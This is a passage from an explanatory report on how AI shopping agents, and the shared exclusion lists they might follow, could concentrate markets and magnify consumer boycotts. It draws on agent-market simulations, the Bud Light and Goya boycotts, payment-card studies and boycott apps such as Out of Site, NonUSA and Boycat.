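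The correction also raised the average price that shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale and halved the benefit they got from a shipment after paying for it. The three largest carriers still had more than twice the share that random choice would have given them.

An online coffee market would probably correct itself less. A roaster can usually fill far more orders relative to demand than a trucking firm can, so it would turn fewer customers away. It also might not raise its price when orders increase. If so, the first-day crowding could last longer than it did in the freight market.

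### Longer lists and four remedies

The number of carriers an agent could see made a large difference with GPT and Gemini, but not with Claude. When GPT agents saw ten or fewer carriers, the three largest ended with 26% to 31% of first choices. Their share reached 40% when agents saw fifteen carriers and 43% when they saw all twenty. With Gemini, it reached 51% at twenty, while with Claude it stayed between 25% and 31% for every list length.

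Much of the increase came from greater overlap between the longer lists. Each short list was a new random selection, so any given carrier appeared on only 15% of three-name lists, whereas the favourite was always on the full list of twenty. When the favourite was listed, GPT agents were less likely to choose it from a long list than from a short one, but they had many more chances to choose it.

Shopping agents may face the same problem if they search more widely than people do, as the agents in Wadi and Ma's study did. A wider search may find one user a better coffee, but if all the agents search widely, more of them will consider the same roasters and can settle on the same favourite.

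Ezaki and colleagues then tried four changes, each with the full list of twenty carriers. Without these changes, the three largest carriers ended with an average of 46% across ten runs. The table gives the average difference from that figure for each change.

| What the researchers changed | Change in the three largest carriers' share | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each carrier's remaining capacity | −17 points | yes |
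| Divided the agents among three model vendors | −5 points | no |
| Kept the carriers in a fixed order | −4 points | no |
| Showed each carrier's recent popularity | −2 points | no |

Showing remaining capacity cut concentration by more than a third and roughly doubled the shippers' benefit, from 0.19 to 0.41. The capacity figure updated during the day, so an agent choosing later could see that the favourite was filling up and pick another carrier. This prevented most of the crowding on the first day. The combined benefit to shippers and carriers also rose as fewer loads went unserved, so the shippers' gain did not just come at the carriers' expense.

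The other three changes had no detectable effect, but each was tested in only five runs, which could have missed a modest benefit from mixing vendors. The researchers also replaced customer ratings with each carrier's true reliability and found no detectable difference in concentration. However, reliability did not affect deliveries in the simulation, so this result is weak evidence about markets where a bad supplier can ruin an order.

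Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day crowding as a worst case. All fifty agents had the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priority. Real companies would write their own instructions, connect different tools and have their own contracts. Shopping agents could be closer to the simulation, since millions of users may rely on one developer's software with few changes.

### Whether different models would make different choices

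The two experiments seem to conflict on whether different models make different choices. In the mock store, market shares varied by model, but in the freight market, all three vendors' models favoured the same carrier on the first day. This may be because freight listings were mostly numbers, and one carrier combined a low price with high reliability. Product listings leave more room for judgement, especially when the products have similar prices and ratings.

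Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can avoid matching one another when they have a reason to. They asked people and 16 language models to answer open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had an incentive either to match an unseen partner's answer or to differ from it. People had human partners, and in the main comparison each model's partner was an independent copy of itself.

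When rewarded for matching, the models gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, they still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. That reward had some effect, since the models matched less often than they did with no reward. In their written reasoning, they often concluded that they should pick something obscure, but two copies that reason in the same way may still pick the same obscure city.

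Models matched their partner's answers less often when the partner was a different model, or when the researchers gave them personas based on the human participants. They were also better at giving different answers when told to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. But even with different models as partners, they matched more often than people did.

These were simple word games, so the percentages do not carry over to shopping. The results suggest, though, that telling each agent to be different would only partly solve the problem of a shared model. The finding about personas may be more useful, since a shopping agent that knows its user's tastes already has something like a persona.

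The choice of models is also limited. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all the agents it covered relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But products built on those models can use quite different information. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini showed no websites in common in 76.7% of comparisons on the same shopping question. PPC Land reported a similar result from France's competition authority, which asked both systems 350 questions from would-be buyers in May 2026.

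This kind of diversity could matter when agents follow the vague ethical instructions discussed earlier, because two agents might read different articles and exclude different roasters. It would make little difference when agents share an exclusion list, because the list contains the same firms whichever model an agent runs on.

### Why a discount may not bring the orders back

In both experiments, some firms sold little or nothing. Besides the two staplers, four carriers in one freight simulation received no first choices in the final week. Agents had compared these firms with others and preferred the others, but an agent never considers a firm on its exclusion list. Neither study tested this difference, so the rest of this section is an inference from their results.

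The formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to the agents' choices makes the difference clear. Each product j has a score, U, which rises with its rating and falls with its price. The chance that an agent buys it is

share of product j = exp(Uj) ÷ [exp(U1) + exp(U2) + … + exp(U8)]

A product with a low score still has some chance of being chosen, and lowering its price increases that chance. Excluding a product removes it from the formula, so its share is zero at any price. The formula also implies that the other products divide its orders in proportion to their existing shares. If the excluded roaster had 20% of orders, each rival's orders would grow by a quarter. In practice, more of the orders might go to the most similar coffee.

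A firm with weak sales can also try to recover by rewriting its product descriptions. The researchers had an AI system rewrite the description of one product in each category. In a quarter of the cases, the product's share changed significantly, and one mousepad gained almost 22 percentage points with GPT-4.1. Rewriting descriptions would not work on subscribers' agents either.

Under the freight price rule, a carrier that receives no requests lowers its price by 10% a day until it reaches the minimum after five days, 37% below where it started. Even at that price, it would get no loads if every agent excluded it. The other nineteen carriers could normally handle all the loads without it, since total capacity was 1.3 times expected demand.

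If only some users subscribe to an exclusion list, a discount can attract the others. Suppose a roaster has 10% of all orders and is then added to a list that 45% of users follow. If the other users keep buying as before, its share falls to 5.5%. To get back to 10% overall, it needs 18.2% of the other users' orders, which means doubling the odds that their agents choose it. At the price sensitivities estimated in the mock store, this would take a price cut of 27% to 35%.

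The roaster would then sell as much coffee as before but bring in 27% to 35% less revenue. If it kept its price, it would lose 45% of its revenue but have less coffee to roast and ship. With a thin profit margin, it might do better to keep its price and accept lower sales. The calculation assumes that rivals do not cut their own prices and that coffee agents respond to price as the mock store's agents did.

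An excluded firm may also miss the chance to rebuild its reputation. In the freight market, one carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but began with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews. It still received work because other carriers were full or expensive, and after carrying 81 loads in the month it finished with a rating of 0.84. Agents that had excluded it would have given it no loads and so no new reviews.

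The remedy that worked best in the freight market would probably not help a target firm much. An agent that sees that a carrier is full has good reason to choose another, because its user wants the load delivered. A subscriber's agent has no similar reason to buy from the roaster just because the roaster has plenty of coffee to sell. Information about spare capacity might help the rivals handle the extra orders, and staggering the list's updates could at least give the roaster more time to adjust.

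## What consumer boycotts cost a firm, and what agents would change

A consumer boycott resembles a shared exclusion list, except that each shopper has to hear about it, agree to join and remember it while shopping. Past boycotts are therefore the closest real evidence of how much revenue a target firm could lose, though their effects vary widely. The American beer Bud Light lost more than a quarter of its sales after a boycott in 2023 and has never fully recovered. The food company Goya sold more than usual for a few weeks when consumers boycotted it in 2020.

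### Bud Light and the lasting loss

In April 2023, the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted Bud Light in a sponsored Instagram post, and many conservatives stopped buying the beer. Sales fell by 28% over the next three months, according to *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, Harvard Business Review, 2024). Purchase incidence, a measure of how often shoppers bought the beer at all, also fell by 28%, which suggests that people mostly gave up Bud Light altogether instead of buying smaller amounts. Sales fell more in predominantly Republican counties than in Democratic ones. Brauwelt, a brewing trade magazine, put the brewer's lost revenue in 2023 at more than $1 billion.

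Few people expected the Bud Light boycott to last. In late April, Liaukonyte told reporters that the earlier boycotts she had studied grew and died within two or three weeks (MPR News, *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023). But she said Bud Light might suffer more because drinkers could easily switch to a similar beer. The later article adds other reasons, including that the brand's customers are politically divided and that other people can see what someone is drinking.

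Shops then made the loss harder to reverse. *Bud Light only has a few months to prevent sustained market share* (Hetzner, 2023) reported in June that retailers would begin reallocating shelf space in September, based on sales data from the preceding months. A shop that gives Bud Light less room will probably sell less of it, even to people who never joined the boycott. Online sales rankings could have a similar effect. If subscribers' agents stopped ordering from the roaster, it would fall in the rankings that other users' agents read.

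Bud Light had been the best-selling beer in US shops. By early July 2024 it was third, with 6.5% of the money spent on beer, behind Modelo Especial with 9.7% and Michelob Ultra with 7.3%, according to WSVN's *Bud Light loses more ground, slipping to No. 3 in America*. The analyst Robert Ottenstein estimated US sales of 12.7 million barrels for 2026, down from 15.8 million in 2024, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Ryan (2026), *AB InBev shifts Bud Light marketing as U.S. sales decline continues*.

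The boycott cannot explain all of this. Bud Light sold 41 million barrels a year at its peak in 2007 and 2008, and a 28% fall from that level would still have left 29.5 million. Ryan also mentions health concerns, weight-loss drugs, cocktails and legal cannabis as reasons Americans drink less beer. In early 2026, Valinsky reported in *Beer sales are struggling. Anheuser-Busch isn’t* that rival light beers were struggling too.

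Anheuser-Busch InBev, the brewer, has done better than Bud Light itself. It also makes Michelob Ultra, now the country's top-selling beer. Licata (2026) reported in October, in *A-B’s US Biz Gains Beer & Spirits Share, Despite Single-Digit Q3 Losses*, that the brewer's US business was still shrinking but had gained market share in both beer and spirits. By August 2026 the brewer had spent 14% less on advertising Bud Light than a year earlier and 38% more on advertising Michelob Ultra, according to Beer Marketer’s Insights' *Bud Light Measured Media Down 14% to $44 Mil* (2026). Some of Bud Light's continuing decline may therefore result from the brewer's choice to back a more promising beer.

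Some people who gave up Bud Light may have switched to Michelob Ultra without knowing or caring that the same company brews it. An exclusion list that named the parent company could prevent such switches, if the agent knew which brands the company owned. Owning many brands would then protect a firm less than it protected Anheuser-Busch InBev in 2023.

### Goya and the buyers who came to its defence

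In July 2020, Goya's chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters answered with a "buycott", a campaign to buy a firm's products to support it. News coverage made the boycott look much stronger than the buycott. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that more than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott.

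In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022), Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, who later studied Bud Light, checked this against the purchases of 33,486 households. They found that Goya's sales rose by 22% and that the increase disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by 56.4%. First-time customers made up 16.9% of Goya's buyers in the first two weeks.

Latino households, Goya's core customers, did not cut their purchases. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) replied in *Comment on “Frontiers”* that Black households did appear to boycott the brand, but that sales rose by 9.2% even in heavily Democratic counties. INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* describes a small, temporary boycott effect in those counties, which supporters' purchases may have outweighed.

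Goya was difficult to boycott because only 7% of American households bought its products regularly, so few people had anything to give up, while anyone could start buying. The boycott had more effect on Goya's beans than on its adobo seasoning, which was harder for shoppers to replace. Bronnenberg and Dubé add that people have little reason to give up a company's products unless they expect enough others to join the boycott and the company to give way.

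They also doubt that political support caused the whole 22% increase. Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with Goya products, which may have worked like a celebrity advertisement. Unanue had announced a large food donation at the same event, and a fundraising campaign bought Goya products for charity. Some of the increase may therefore have come from people who saw the brand more often.

Axios reported in *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) that the brand had no comparable wave of supporters. Bud Light's response to the controversy also angered people on the left, who might otherwise have bought more. The two cases suggest that a firm's loss depends heavily on whether its supporters react and how easily its opponents can buy something else.

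### Card payments after 116 corporate stances

Two cases cannot show what usually happens. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) studied 116 occasions between 2011 and early 2022 when a US firm took a controversial position on an issue such as gun control, abortion or gay rights. They used records from a payment card company that cover about 20% of US consumption. The records show how much each cardholder spent at a firm, but not which products they bought.

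To estimate what a firm would have earned without its stance, Conway and Boxell built a weighted average from the sales of thousands of other firms and the firm's own sales a year earlier. They chose the weights so that the average moved in step with the firm's sales for the two years before the stance, then followed it past that date. If the average stayed level while the firm's sales rose by 3%, they attributed the 3% to the stance. They left out the firm's closest competitors because the controversy might have affected their sales too. As a check, they repeated the analysis with every stance dated one year earlier, and supporters and opponents did not diverge after these false dates.

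The researchers also had to work out who agreed with each stance. Holders of more than 30 million cards had made donations, for example to a campaign group, that revealed their likely views. A model trained on these donors' other purchases correctly classified 82% of a separate set of donors. Conway and Boxell used it to rank everyone else by how likely they were to agree.

In the month after a firm took a widely known stance, donors who opposed it spent 12% less there, and donors who agreed spent 19% more. Other customers reacted about half as strongly. Before adjustment for other changes at the firm, spending fell about 6% in the most opposed tenth and rose about 9% in the most supportive tenth. Total revenue rose 3% on average, partly because firms tended to take positions their customers already shared. A list maker can choose any target, so a firm on an exclusion list may have fewer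 sympathetic customers than the firms in this study.

The figures of 12% and 19% already account for awareness, since they describe a stance that 25% of people had heard of. Only three of the 116 stances were better known, and the median awareness was 3%. Conway and Boxell measured awareness with daily surveys that asked people whether they had recently heard good or bad news about a firm. If 20% had heard something before the stance and 24% had afterwards, they would divide the 4-point rise by the 80% who had heard nothing before, which gives an awareness of 5%.

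Conway and Boxell assume that a group's reaction grows in proportion to its awareness. Dividing the reaction by the awareness level of 0.25 therefore implies that, among donors who had heard the news, opponents cut their spending by 48% and supporters increased theirs by 76%. At the median awareness of 3%, spending changes by only −1.4% among opponents and +2.3% among supporters. The figures for full awareness are extrapolations, because only about 40% of people had heard of even the best-known stance.

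Bud Light lost 28% of its revenue, more than the 19% that this method gives at 40% awareness for a firm whose customers were all opposed donors. Conway and Boxell's data do not include the Bud Light boycott, because they end too early and leave out brands that people buy only through other retailers. A boycott can therefore exceed the average without software.

### The revenue formula with and without agents

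Conway and Boxell divide a firm's customers into groups and add up the effect of each group's reaction:

revenue change = sum over groups of (share of revenue × awareness × response)

The response is the change in spending among people who know about the stance. Suppose the coffee roaster takes a position that 25% of people hear about. Customers who oppose it bring in 30% of its revenue, customers who agree bring in 20%, and the rest do not react. Using the donors' reactions for both groups, the effects are

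opposed customers: 0.30 × 0.25 × (−0.48) = −3.6%

supportive customers: 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.76 = +3.8%

The roaster gains 0.2% overall and might not notice that anything had happened.

Now suppose that shopping agents make every purchase for a group of opposed customers who bring in 10% of the roaster's revenue, a third of the opposed total, and that these agents follow an exclusion list naming the roaster. Awareness and compliance are complete for these orders, so the roaster loses all of them. The remaining opposed customers, who bring in 20% of revenue, still shop for themselves and spend 12% less, which costs the roaster another 2.4% of its revenue. Supporters again add 3.8%. The net change in revenue is −10% − 2.4% + 3.8% = −8.6%.

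Opinions of the roaster are the same in both calculations. The result also holds if customers react like ordinary cardholders instead of donors. With reactions of −6% and +9%, the roaster breaks even without agents and loses 9.4% with them.

The example assumes that subscribers are typical of the opposed customers. The people most willing to boycott the roaster would probably be the first to subscribe. In the extreme case, subscribers would account for the whole 3.6% that the roaster was going to lose anyway, and opposed customers without agents would not react at all. The total would then be −10% + 3.8% = −6.2%. Under these assumptions, the true figure should lie between −6.2% and −8.6%.

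### What changes when agents do the refusing

The largest difference is in compliance. Conway and Boxell estimate that opposed donors who had heard about a firm's stance kept about half their spending there. They may have liked its products, found the alternatives inconvenient or not cared enough to switch. A subscriber's agent would refuse every order from the firm, even if the user had subscribed because of a different firm and had no strong feelings about this one.

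Goya's customers lived mostly in Democratic-leaning areas, and many had reason to dislike Unanue's remarks, but they kept buying out of loyalty and habit. If agents had withheld purchases worth 22% of Goya's usual revenue, the loss would have cancelled out the temporary rise in sales and continued after the rise ended three weeks later.

Agents can also boycott a firm over news that their users never hear. If a list maker adds the roaster over a matter that never reaches a newspaper, subscribers' agents will still stop buying. The roaster might do worse from an obscure controversy than from a famous one, because its supporters would not hear about it either. If only 3% of people knew about the roaster's stance, the loss in the example would grow from 8.6% to 9.8%.

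Forgetting has a similar effect. Conway and Boxell found that the gap between supportive and opposed donors shrank by about half over ten months, and that the gap among other customers had largely closed after a year. An exclusion list stays in force until someone changes it, so the supporters' extra purchases would fade while the agents' refusals continued. The table applies these changes to the roaster, assuming that both groups' reactions halve after ten months.

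| Case | Opposed orders through agents | Other opposed orders | Supporters' orders | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known stance, no agents | none | −3.6% | +3.8% | +0.2% |
| Well-known stance, with agents | −10% | −2.4% | +3.8% | −8.6% |
| The same stance ten months later, with agents | −10% | −1.2% | +1.9% | −9.3% |
| Little-known stance, with agents | −10% | −0.3% | +0.5% | −9.8% |

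The loss would also arrive faster. Bud Light's brewer had about five months between the Instagram post and the September review of shelf space. The roaster's subscribers could disappear overnight, leaving it with coffee it had already bought and staff it had already scheduled. Nobody could call off the Bud Light boycott, but a list maker can restore the roaster's orders just as quickly by removing its name from the list.

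The usual ways of winning customers back would do little in the meantime. Anheuser-Busch InBev raised Bud Light's advertising spending to $125.2 million in 2023 and has since used celebrities and sports sponsorship, but the decline has not reversed. Advertising could still reach the roaster's other customers or persuade a subscriber to override the list, but neither advertising nor a discount would sway a subscriber's agent.

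A silent exclusion could be less useful to the campaigners, however. Boycotts can be protected political protest, and many aim at publicity more than at sales. Bronnenberg and Dubé quote the management scholar Brayden King, who considers media attention the best predictor of a boycott's success. Goya's board voted to censure Unanue within six months, although the boycott had not reduced the company's sales. A roaster that loses a tenth of its orders without knowing why can't tell what the campaigners want it to change. The list maker would have to announce the listing and its reasons, which would also alert the roaster's supporters.

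### What would limit the loss

The roaster's supporters could also have their agents follow a list of firms to favour, and those agents would keep buying long after a human supporter had forgotten. Such a list could bring the roaster new customers, as the buycott did for Goya. Suppose 7% of households are regular customers, the same proportion as Goya had. If another 0.6% of households began buying at the average rate, revenue would rise by about 8.6%, enough to cancel the loss in the example.

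A favourable list is likely to help each firm on it less than an exclusion list hurts each firm it names. A household can avoid a hundred roasters at once, but it drinks only so much coffee. If a list recommends twenty roasters, they must share the subscribers' orders, and each may gain little. If a list excludes twenty, each can lose all the orders it used to get from subscribers. The roaster's best hope might be to become the single firm that a large group wants to defend, which would require the kind of publicity Goya received.

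The number of subscribers matters even more. In the example, agents that follow one list handle a third of the revenue from opposed customers, and nothing close to that exists today. If the proportion were 3%, the roaster would lose only 0.6%. The loss also depends on how much subscribers used to spend there. Conway and Boxell found that firms already earned more from people who shared their views than from people who did not, so a list could have many subscribers but include few of the roaster's customers.

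Having products that are hard to replace would protect some firms. An agent can replace one medium roast with another, but a user whose agent cannot find an acceptable alternative to a favourite seasoning may override the list or stop using it. Developers would influence how often this happened. An agent that reported "no match because of your list" would give the user a chance to reconsider, while one that bought a different seasoning without saying so might not. The most exposed firms would be those selling ordinary goods with many close equivalents, which people are also likely to let an agent reorder without checking.

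## Boycott software that carries a shared list

Several programs already apply shared exclusion lists while people shop. They provide evidence on how often people override a list and how mistakes get into one, but not on how agents would affect a firm's sales, because users still make the purchases themselves. Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) described and tested a browser extension in *Out of Site* that hid or flagged boycotted firms in Google and Amazon results. They also decided in advance which boycotts their software should not support.

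### How Out of Site worked

A user installed the extension in Chrome or Firefox and joined one or more campaigns. Each campaign was a file on the researchers' server that listed keywords and web addresses for the target firms and specified what the extension should do when one appeared. The keywords for the clothing company G-III, for example, included "Calvin Klein" and "Tommy Hilfiger". An organiser could change the list at any time without asking participants to do anything.

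The researchers tested two campaigns. GrabYourWallet was a boycott of companies with ties to Donald Trump or his family, and its organisers kept the list of targets. Stop Animal Testing used a list of cosmetics and household products from the animal rights group PETA. These groups decided what to boycott, but the researchers built the files, using Wikipedia and public records to work out which brands each company owned.

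The extension could remove a search result, move it to the bottom of the page or grey it out. It could also ask the participant to contact the company, with a link to a pre-addressed email, or interrupt a visit to the company's website. Participants chose how forceful it was. On the "High" setting, GrabYourWallet's targets disappeared from Google results, while on "Medium" they stayed, with a message beside them. Even on "High", a participant could open a blocked website by trying again within the hour.

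A menu showed how many people had joined each campaign and how many visits or results the extension had blocked or altered. Participants could also see their own contribution. Li and colleagues expected visible progress to keep people involved, but knew a count near zero could discourage them, so they started the counters with figures from their pilot testers.

The counters recorded changes to web pages rather than lost purchases, so a participant could add to the total by searching for a firm they had never meant to buy from. A similar counter for shopping agents could be more informative if it recorded orders the agents would otherwise have placed. It could also give campaigners something to publicise when a target firm's sales fell without public protest.

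### What the participants did

The first deployment lasted 18 days and had 42 participants. The second lasted four weeks, with 26 of the same people and 19 new ones. The extension altered 660 web pages in the first deployment (about 16 per participant) and 480 in the second (about 11 per participant). Over the two deployments, it removed 1,065 ordinary search links and 165 advertising links, and it interrupted 156 direct visits to target firms' websites.

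GrabYourWallet accounted for almost all the altered pages. The animal testing campaign worked only on Amazon, where it affected 40 products in each deployment. GrabYourWallet was also boycotting Amazon, so it steered people away from the only shop where the animal testing campaign could operate. In the first deployment, the extension enrolled everyone in both campaigns by default.

Some participants went to a target firm's competitors. One searched for a history book, got results without Amazon, and clicked links to Barnes & Noble and AbeBooks. The researchers did not track purchases, so the study can't show whether any firm gained or lost sales.

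Of the 61 participants, 17 exempted a firm from the boycott, and 16 of those exempted Amazon. Other exempted firms included Papa John's and Walmart. In the first deployment, five people lowered GrabYourWallet to "Medium", three of them after they couldn't find something they needed on Google. One interviewee thought "Medium" would be better when only one company on Amazon made a product, or when a student wanted a discounted Papa John's pizza.

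These users had volunteered to test boycott software, and almost all who answered the survey had taken part in boycotts before. That even they made exemptions supports the earlier suggestion that hard-to-replace firms would lose less. In the example where 45% of users follow one list, if a quarter of those subscribers exempted a target firm, about 34% of users would still exclude it. An ordinary coffee roaster would probably get few exemptions. However, the sample was small, and the extension probably encouraged exemptions by telling people when it had hidden something and offering a link to exempt the firm.

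The starting settings seem to have mattered too. Everyone in the first deployment began on "High", and interviews showed that many users did not know they could leave a campaign. When new participants chose their own strength in the second version, 7 of 19 picked "Medium" or "Low".

### The boycotts that the developers obstructed

Early in the design process, Li and colleagues listed four harmful uses of their software and changed the design to make each harder. They drew up the list quickly, after reading research and recent news, holding a meeting and talking to colleagues. They called this method heuristic preventative design.

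One concern was that the extension could cut people off from information. A campaign against oil companies might remove all mention of them from search results, including news that could change a participant's mind about the boycott. The researchers therefore left news stories and Wikipedia pages alone and targeted only commercial results.

The researchers later moved this boundary after a fairly positive Yelp review of Hobby Lobby, a craft shop chain on GrabYourWallet's list, appeared prominently in the filtered results. They had originally left reviews visible because reviews might tell people something new, but they decided that the harm to the boycotts outweighed this benefit and changed the extension to treat Yelp as commercial. The developers thus decided for all users how to balance a campaign's success against what its participants could read.

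Their second concern was hate groups. They had planned a simple form that would let anyone create a campaign and share it with others, but neo-Nazis could have used it to organise a boycott of companies with Jewish or African-American chief executives. The researchers stopped work on the form and made every campaign depend on activation through their server, so that a gatekeeper could refuse some of them. They suggested three rules for this gatekeeper:

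- The organiser cannot be a hate group as defined by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation.
- The campaign cannot select targets by characteristics that US law protects, such as race or religion, or by sexual orientation or gender identity.
- No government can use the extension.

The notices, exemptions and strength settings addressed the concern that the extension might take too much control away from its users. A daily limit on appeals to contact companies addressed the remaining concern, that campaigns might flood companies with email.

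Only the two test campaigns ran, so no one had to apply the gatekeeper's rules to a disputed case, though such cases would be easy to find. For example, US law protects people from discrimination by national origin, and a gatekeeper would have to decide whether that rules out a campaign against all American-owned brands or all Israeli-owned brands. Such a campaign could be seen as selecting firms by nationality or as protesting a government's conduct. Allowing only one of these campaigns would mean taking a side, and refusing both would prevent a common kind of political boycott.

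The developers therefore make some of the political choices for users. They decide which campaigns the software can offer, and in this case they also proposed whose definition of a hate group to use. Li and colleagues wanted the extension to serve both progressive and conservative boycotts, but they recognised that their two test campaigns appealed to people with somewhat similar politics.

They defend refusing some lists as ordinary harm prevention. They accept that this rests on values, but argue that very large majorities share them. A developer who takes no precautions makes harmful campaigns cheaper to run, whereas an organiser who is turned away would have to find the time and money to build another tool. They compare their gatekeeper to Apple's App Store, which also reviews software before people can download it.

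This defence is convincing for a list that targets firms because of their owners' race. Refusing such a list protects people from being excluded for who they are, and a developer who accepted every list would have to carry it too. The defence is weaker when large parts of the public disagree about the boycott. Even with a good reason, the refusal is still the developer's decision rather than the user's, and the developer has to answer for which lists it refuses.

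Software that provides information without organising a boycott requires fewer decisions of this kind, but still some. Goods Unite Us' *App* describes a program that displays political donations by companies and their senior employees. The organisation calls the app "politically agnostic" and reports hundreds of thousands of downloads by Democrats and Republicans. But it chose to measure donations, so the app would show nothing bad about a roaster that cheated its growers but gave no money to politicians.

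### Danish apps for avoiding American goods

Boycott apps have since reached much larger audiences. In January 2026, when President Trump stepped up his demands for Greenland, two apps for avoiding American products rose to the top of Denmark's download charts. 9to5Mac's *In wake of Greenland dispute, anti-U.S. shopping apps climb Denmark’s App Store* reported that one of them, NonUSA, went from 441st place on 9 January to first in less than two weeks. Min (2026) noted that both apps also suggest local alternatives.

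*Trump’s Greenland crisis triggered a surge in apps designed to help shoppers* (Brooks, 2026) reports the makers' own download figures. NonUSA had passed 100,000 downloads by early February, with more than 25,000 on 21 January alone. Made O'Meter had also passed 100,000 since its launch in March 2025, including about 30,000 in three days in late January. Fortune (2026) reported a much lower estimate for Made O'Meter, 11,000 downloads in January, from the analytics company Appfigures. That estimate was published on 23 January and may cover only Denmark, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

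NonUSA had about 46,000 users in Denmark and Made O'Meter more than 20,000. Even if no one used both, that is only about 1% of the population. No one seems to have measured the apps' effect on sales. Christina Gravert, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, told Brooks that only 1% to 3% of the products on Danish grocery shelves were American. She thought the apps might have more effect if they persuaded supermarkets to stop stocking some of those products. Made O'Meter's creator, Ian Rosenfeldt, did not expect to damage the US economy but hoped to send supermarkets a message.

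Interest also faded quickly. Made O'Meter's users scanned almost 40,000 products on 23 January but only about 5,000 a day in early February, which was still ten times the level of the previous summer. A standing instruction to a shopping agent would not fade this way.

### When AI decides which products to avoid

Users of the Made O'Meter app can set rules such as "No USA-owned brands" without naming any firms. The app uses AI to identify products from a photograph and look up where they come from. This resembles the earlier case in which users give their agents a general ethical instruction and a shared model determines which firms that instruction covers.

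The app's makers claim more than 95% accuracy. Even at that rate, many of its warnings could be wrong if few of the products are American. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 groceries, 20 of them American, and is right about 95% of the American products and 95% of the others. It would correctly flag 19 American products and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so nearly three quarters of the flagged products would not be American.

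People using the app probably do better than this, because they are more likely to scan products they already suspect. If 200 of the 1,000 products were American, the same error rates would give 190 correct flags and 40 wrong ones. An agent that checked everything its user might buy would be closer to the first case.

Apps can also disagree because they use different criteria. Canadian shoppers also have several apps for finding local products, and in September 2026 The Canadian Press tried three of them on common groceries. The table gives some results from CP24's *Here's how Buy Canadian scanner apps did on identifying food origins* (2026).

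| Product | Buy Beaver | O SCANada | Maple Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft peanut butter | 0 out of 100 | not Canadian-owned, made in Quebec | made in Canada |
| Redpath sugar | 70 out of 100 | not Canadian-owned | product of Canada |
| French's ketchup | 70 out of 100 | not Canadian-owned, made in Ontario | made in Canada, but not a product of Canada |

Some of these results contain mistakes. Buy Beaver did not identify Kraft's peanut butter as made in Canada. It also described most of the ingredients in Redpath's sugar as Canadian, although Canada's climate is unsuitable for sugar cane and Canadian refineries import most of their supply.

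Other differences come from the makers' criteria. Buy Beaver scores a product on where it is made, where its ingredients come from and where its parent company is based. Maple Scan checks products against the government's rules for labels such as "made in Canada" (CCentral's *Looking to identify and shop Canadian products*, 2025). Bonnie Simpson, a consumer researcher at Western University, advised shoppers to pick one app and find out who made it and how it reaches its results (BNN Bloomberg's *Buy Canadian scanner apps have exploded online*, 2026).

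A foreign-owned roaster with a local factory could therefore do well under one app and badly under another. As long as shoppers use several apps, these differences partly protect it. If a developer built one app's database into a popular shopping agent, that app's definition of a local firm would apply to most of the agent's users, including many who had never read it.

### Buycott, No Thanks and Boycat

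Buycott, an older barcode app, lets users write the lists. FreshFruitPortal's *Produce companies targeted in cause-related 'Buycott' smartphone app* explains that a campaign consists of a goal and a list of companies to support or avoid. When someone scans a product, the app traces its ownership to the top parent company and checks whether that company conflicts with the user's campaigns. Buycott is close to the open system that Li and colleagues decided not to release, but a bad list does less harm there because the app only informs shoppers and does not hide anything from them.

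Ahmed Bashbash developed No Thanks, an app for boycotting companies with links to Israel. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel-Palestine war*, the app used two boycott websites to compile its list and passed 100,000 downloads within 17 days of its launch in November 2023. An error on either website could have reached everyone who used the app. The current store page, BashSquare's *No Thanks app*, describes a more open system, with evidence and user votes on entries, community lists and a way to report mistakes.

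A list maker also has to decide how strong a firm's link to a cause must be to justify listing it. PalestinePact, a browser extension that blurs products, includes the French food company Danone because of a 20% holding connected with Strauss, an Israeli food group. Boycat handles this with levels. Its Palestine campaign follows a ranking based on the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement, and users choose how far down the ranking to go.

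Boycat claims that more than 3 million shoppers use its phone app, far more than the 6,000 who use its browser extension. It also claims that these shoppers have redirected over $500 million from companies that conflict with their values, or about $167 per shopper. Boycat bases this figure on its own research, its number of active users and average consumer spending, so it is an estimate of what users might have spent elsewhere, not a measurement of any firm's lost sales.

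Boycat acknowledges that its data is "not always perfect" and lets users report wrongly flagged brands, and its own team reviews the reports. A firm's staff could install the extension and report an error, but Boycat would still be judging a complaint about its own list. During the review, shoppers can ignore a wrong warning, but a subscriber's agent would keep refusing to buy from the brand.

App stores also decide which boycott apps to carry. Google removed No Thanks on 30 November 2023 and restored it three days later with a new description. The developers said the problem was a sentence inviting shoppers to check whether a product supported "killing children in Palestine". In March 2024 Google removed Boycat too. AppCensorship's *Google censors boycott app, for alleged "misinformation"* (2024) reported that Google objected to a statement that Caterpillar had designed its D9 bulldozers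 specifically for the Israeli army. Boycat had supplied sources for the claim. AppCensorship, which campaigns against app removals, argued that courts should settle such questions.

In both cases, Google reportedly objected to the app's wording, not to the boycott itself. This is a narrower test than the one Li and colleagues proposed, but removing an app made all of its lists unavailable to new Android users, even if Google objected to only one statement.

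Boycat now also offers BuycatFinds, an AI shopping assistant that comes closer to the full scenario than the other programs here. When a user asks for a product, the assistant filters out brands that the BDS movement has flagged and links to others on Amazon. The user still makes the purchase, but if the assistant could also pay, it would be a shopping agent with a shared exclusion list.

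## The Mississippi boycott and what makes refusing to buy political

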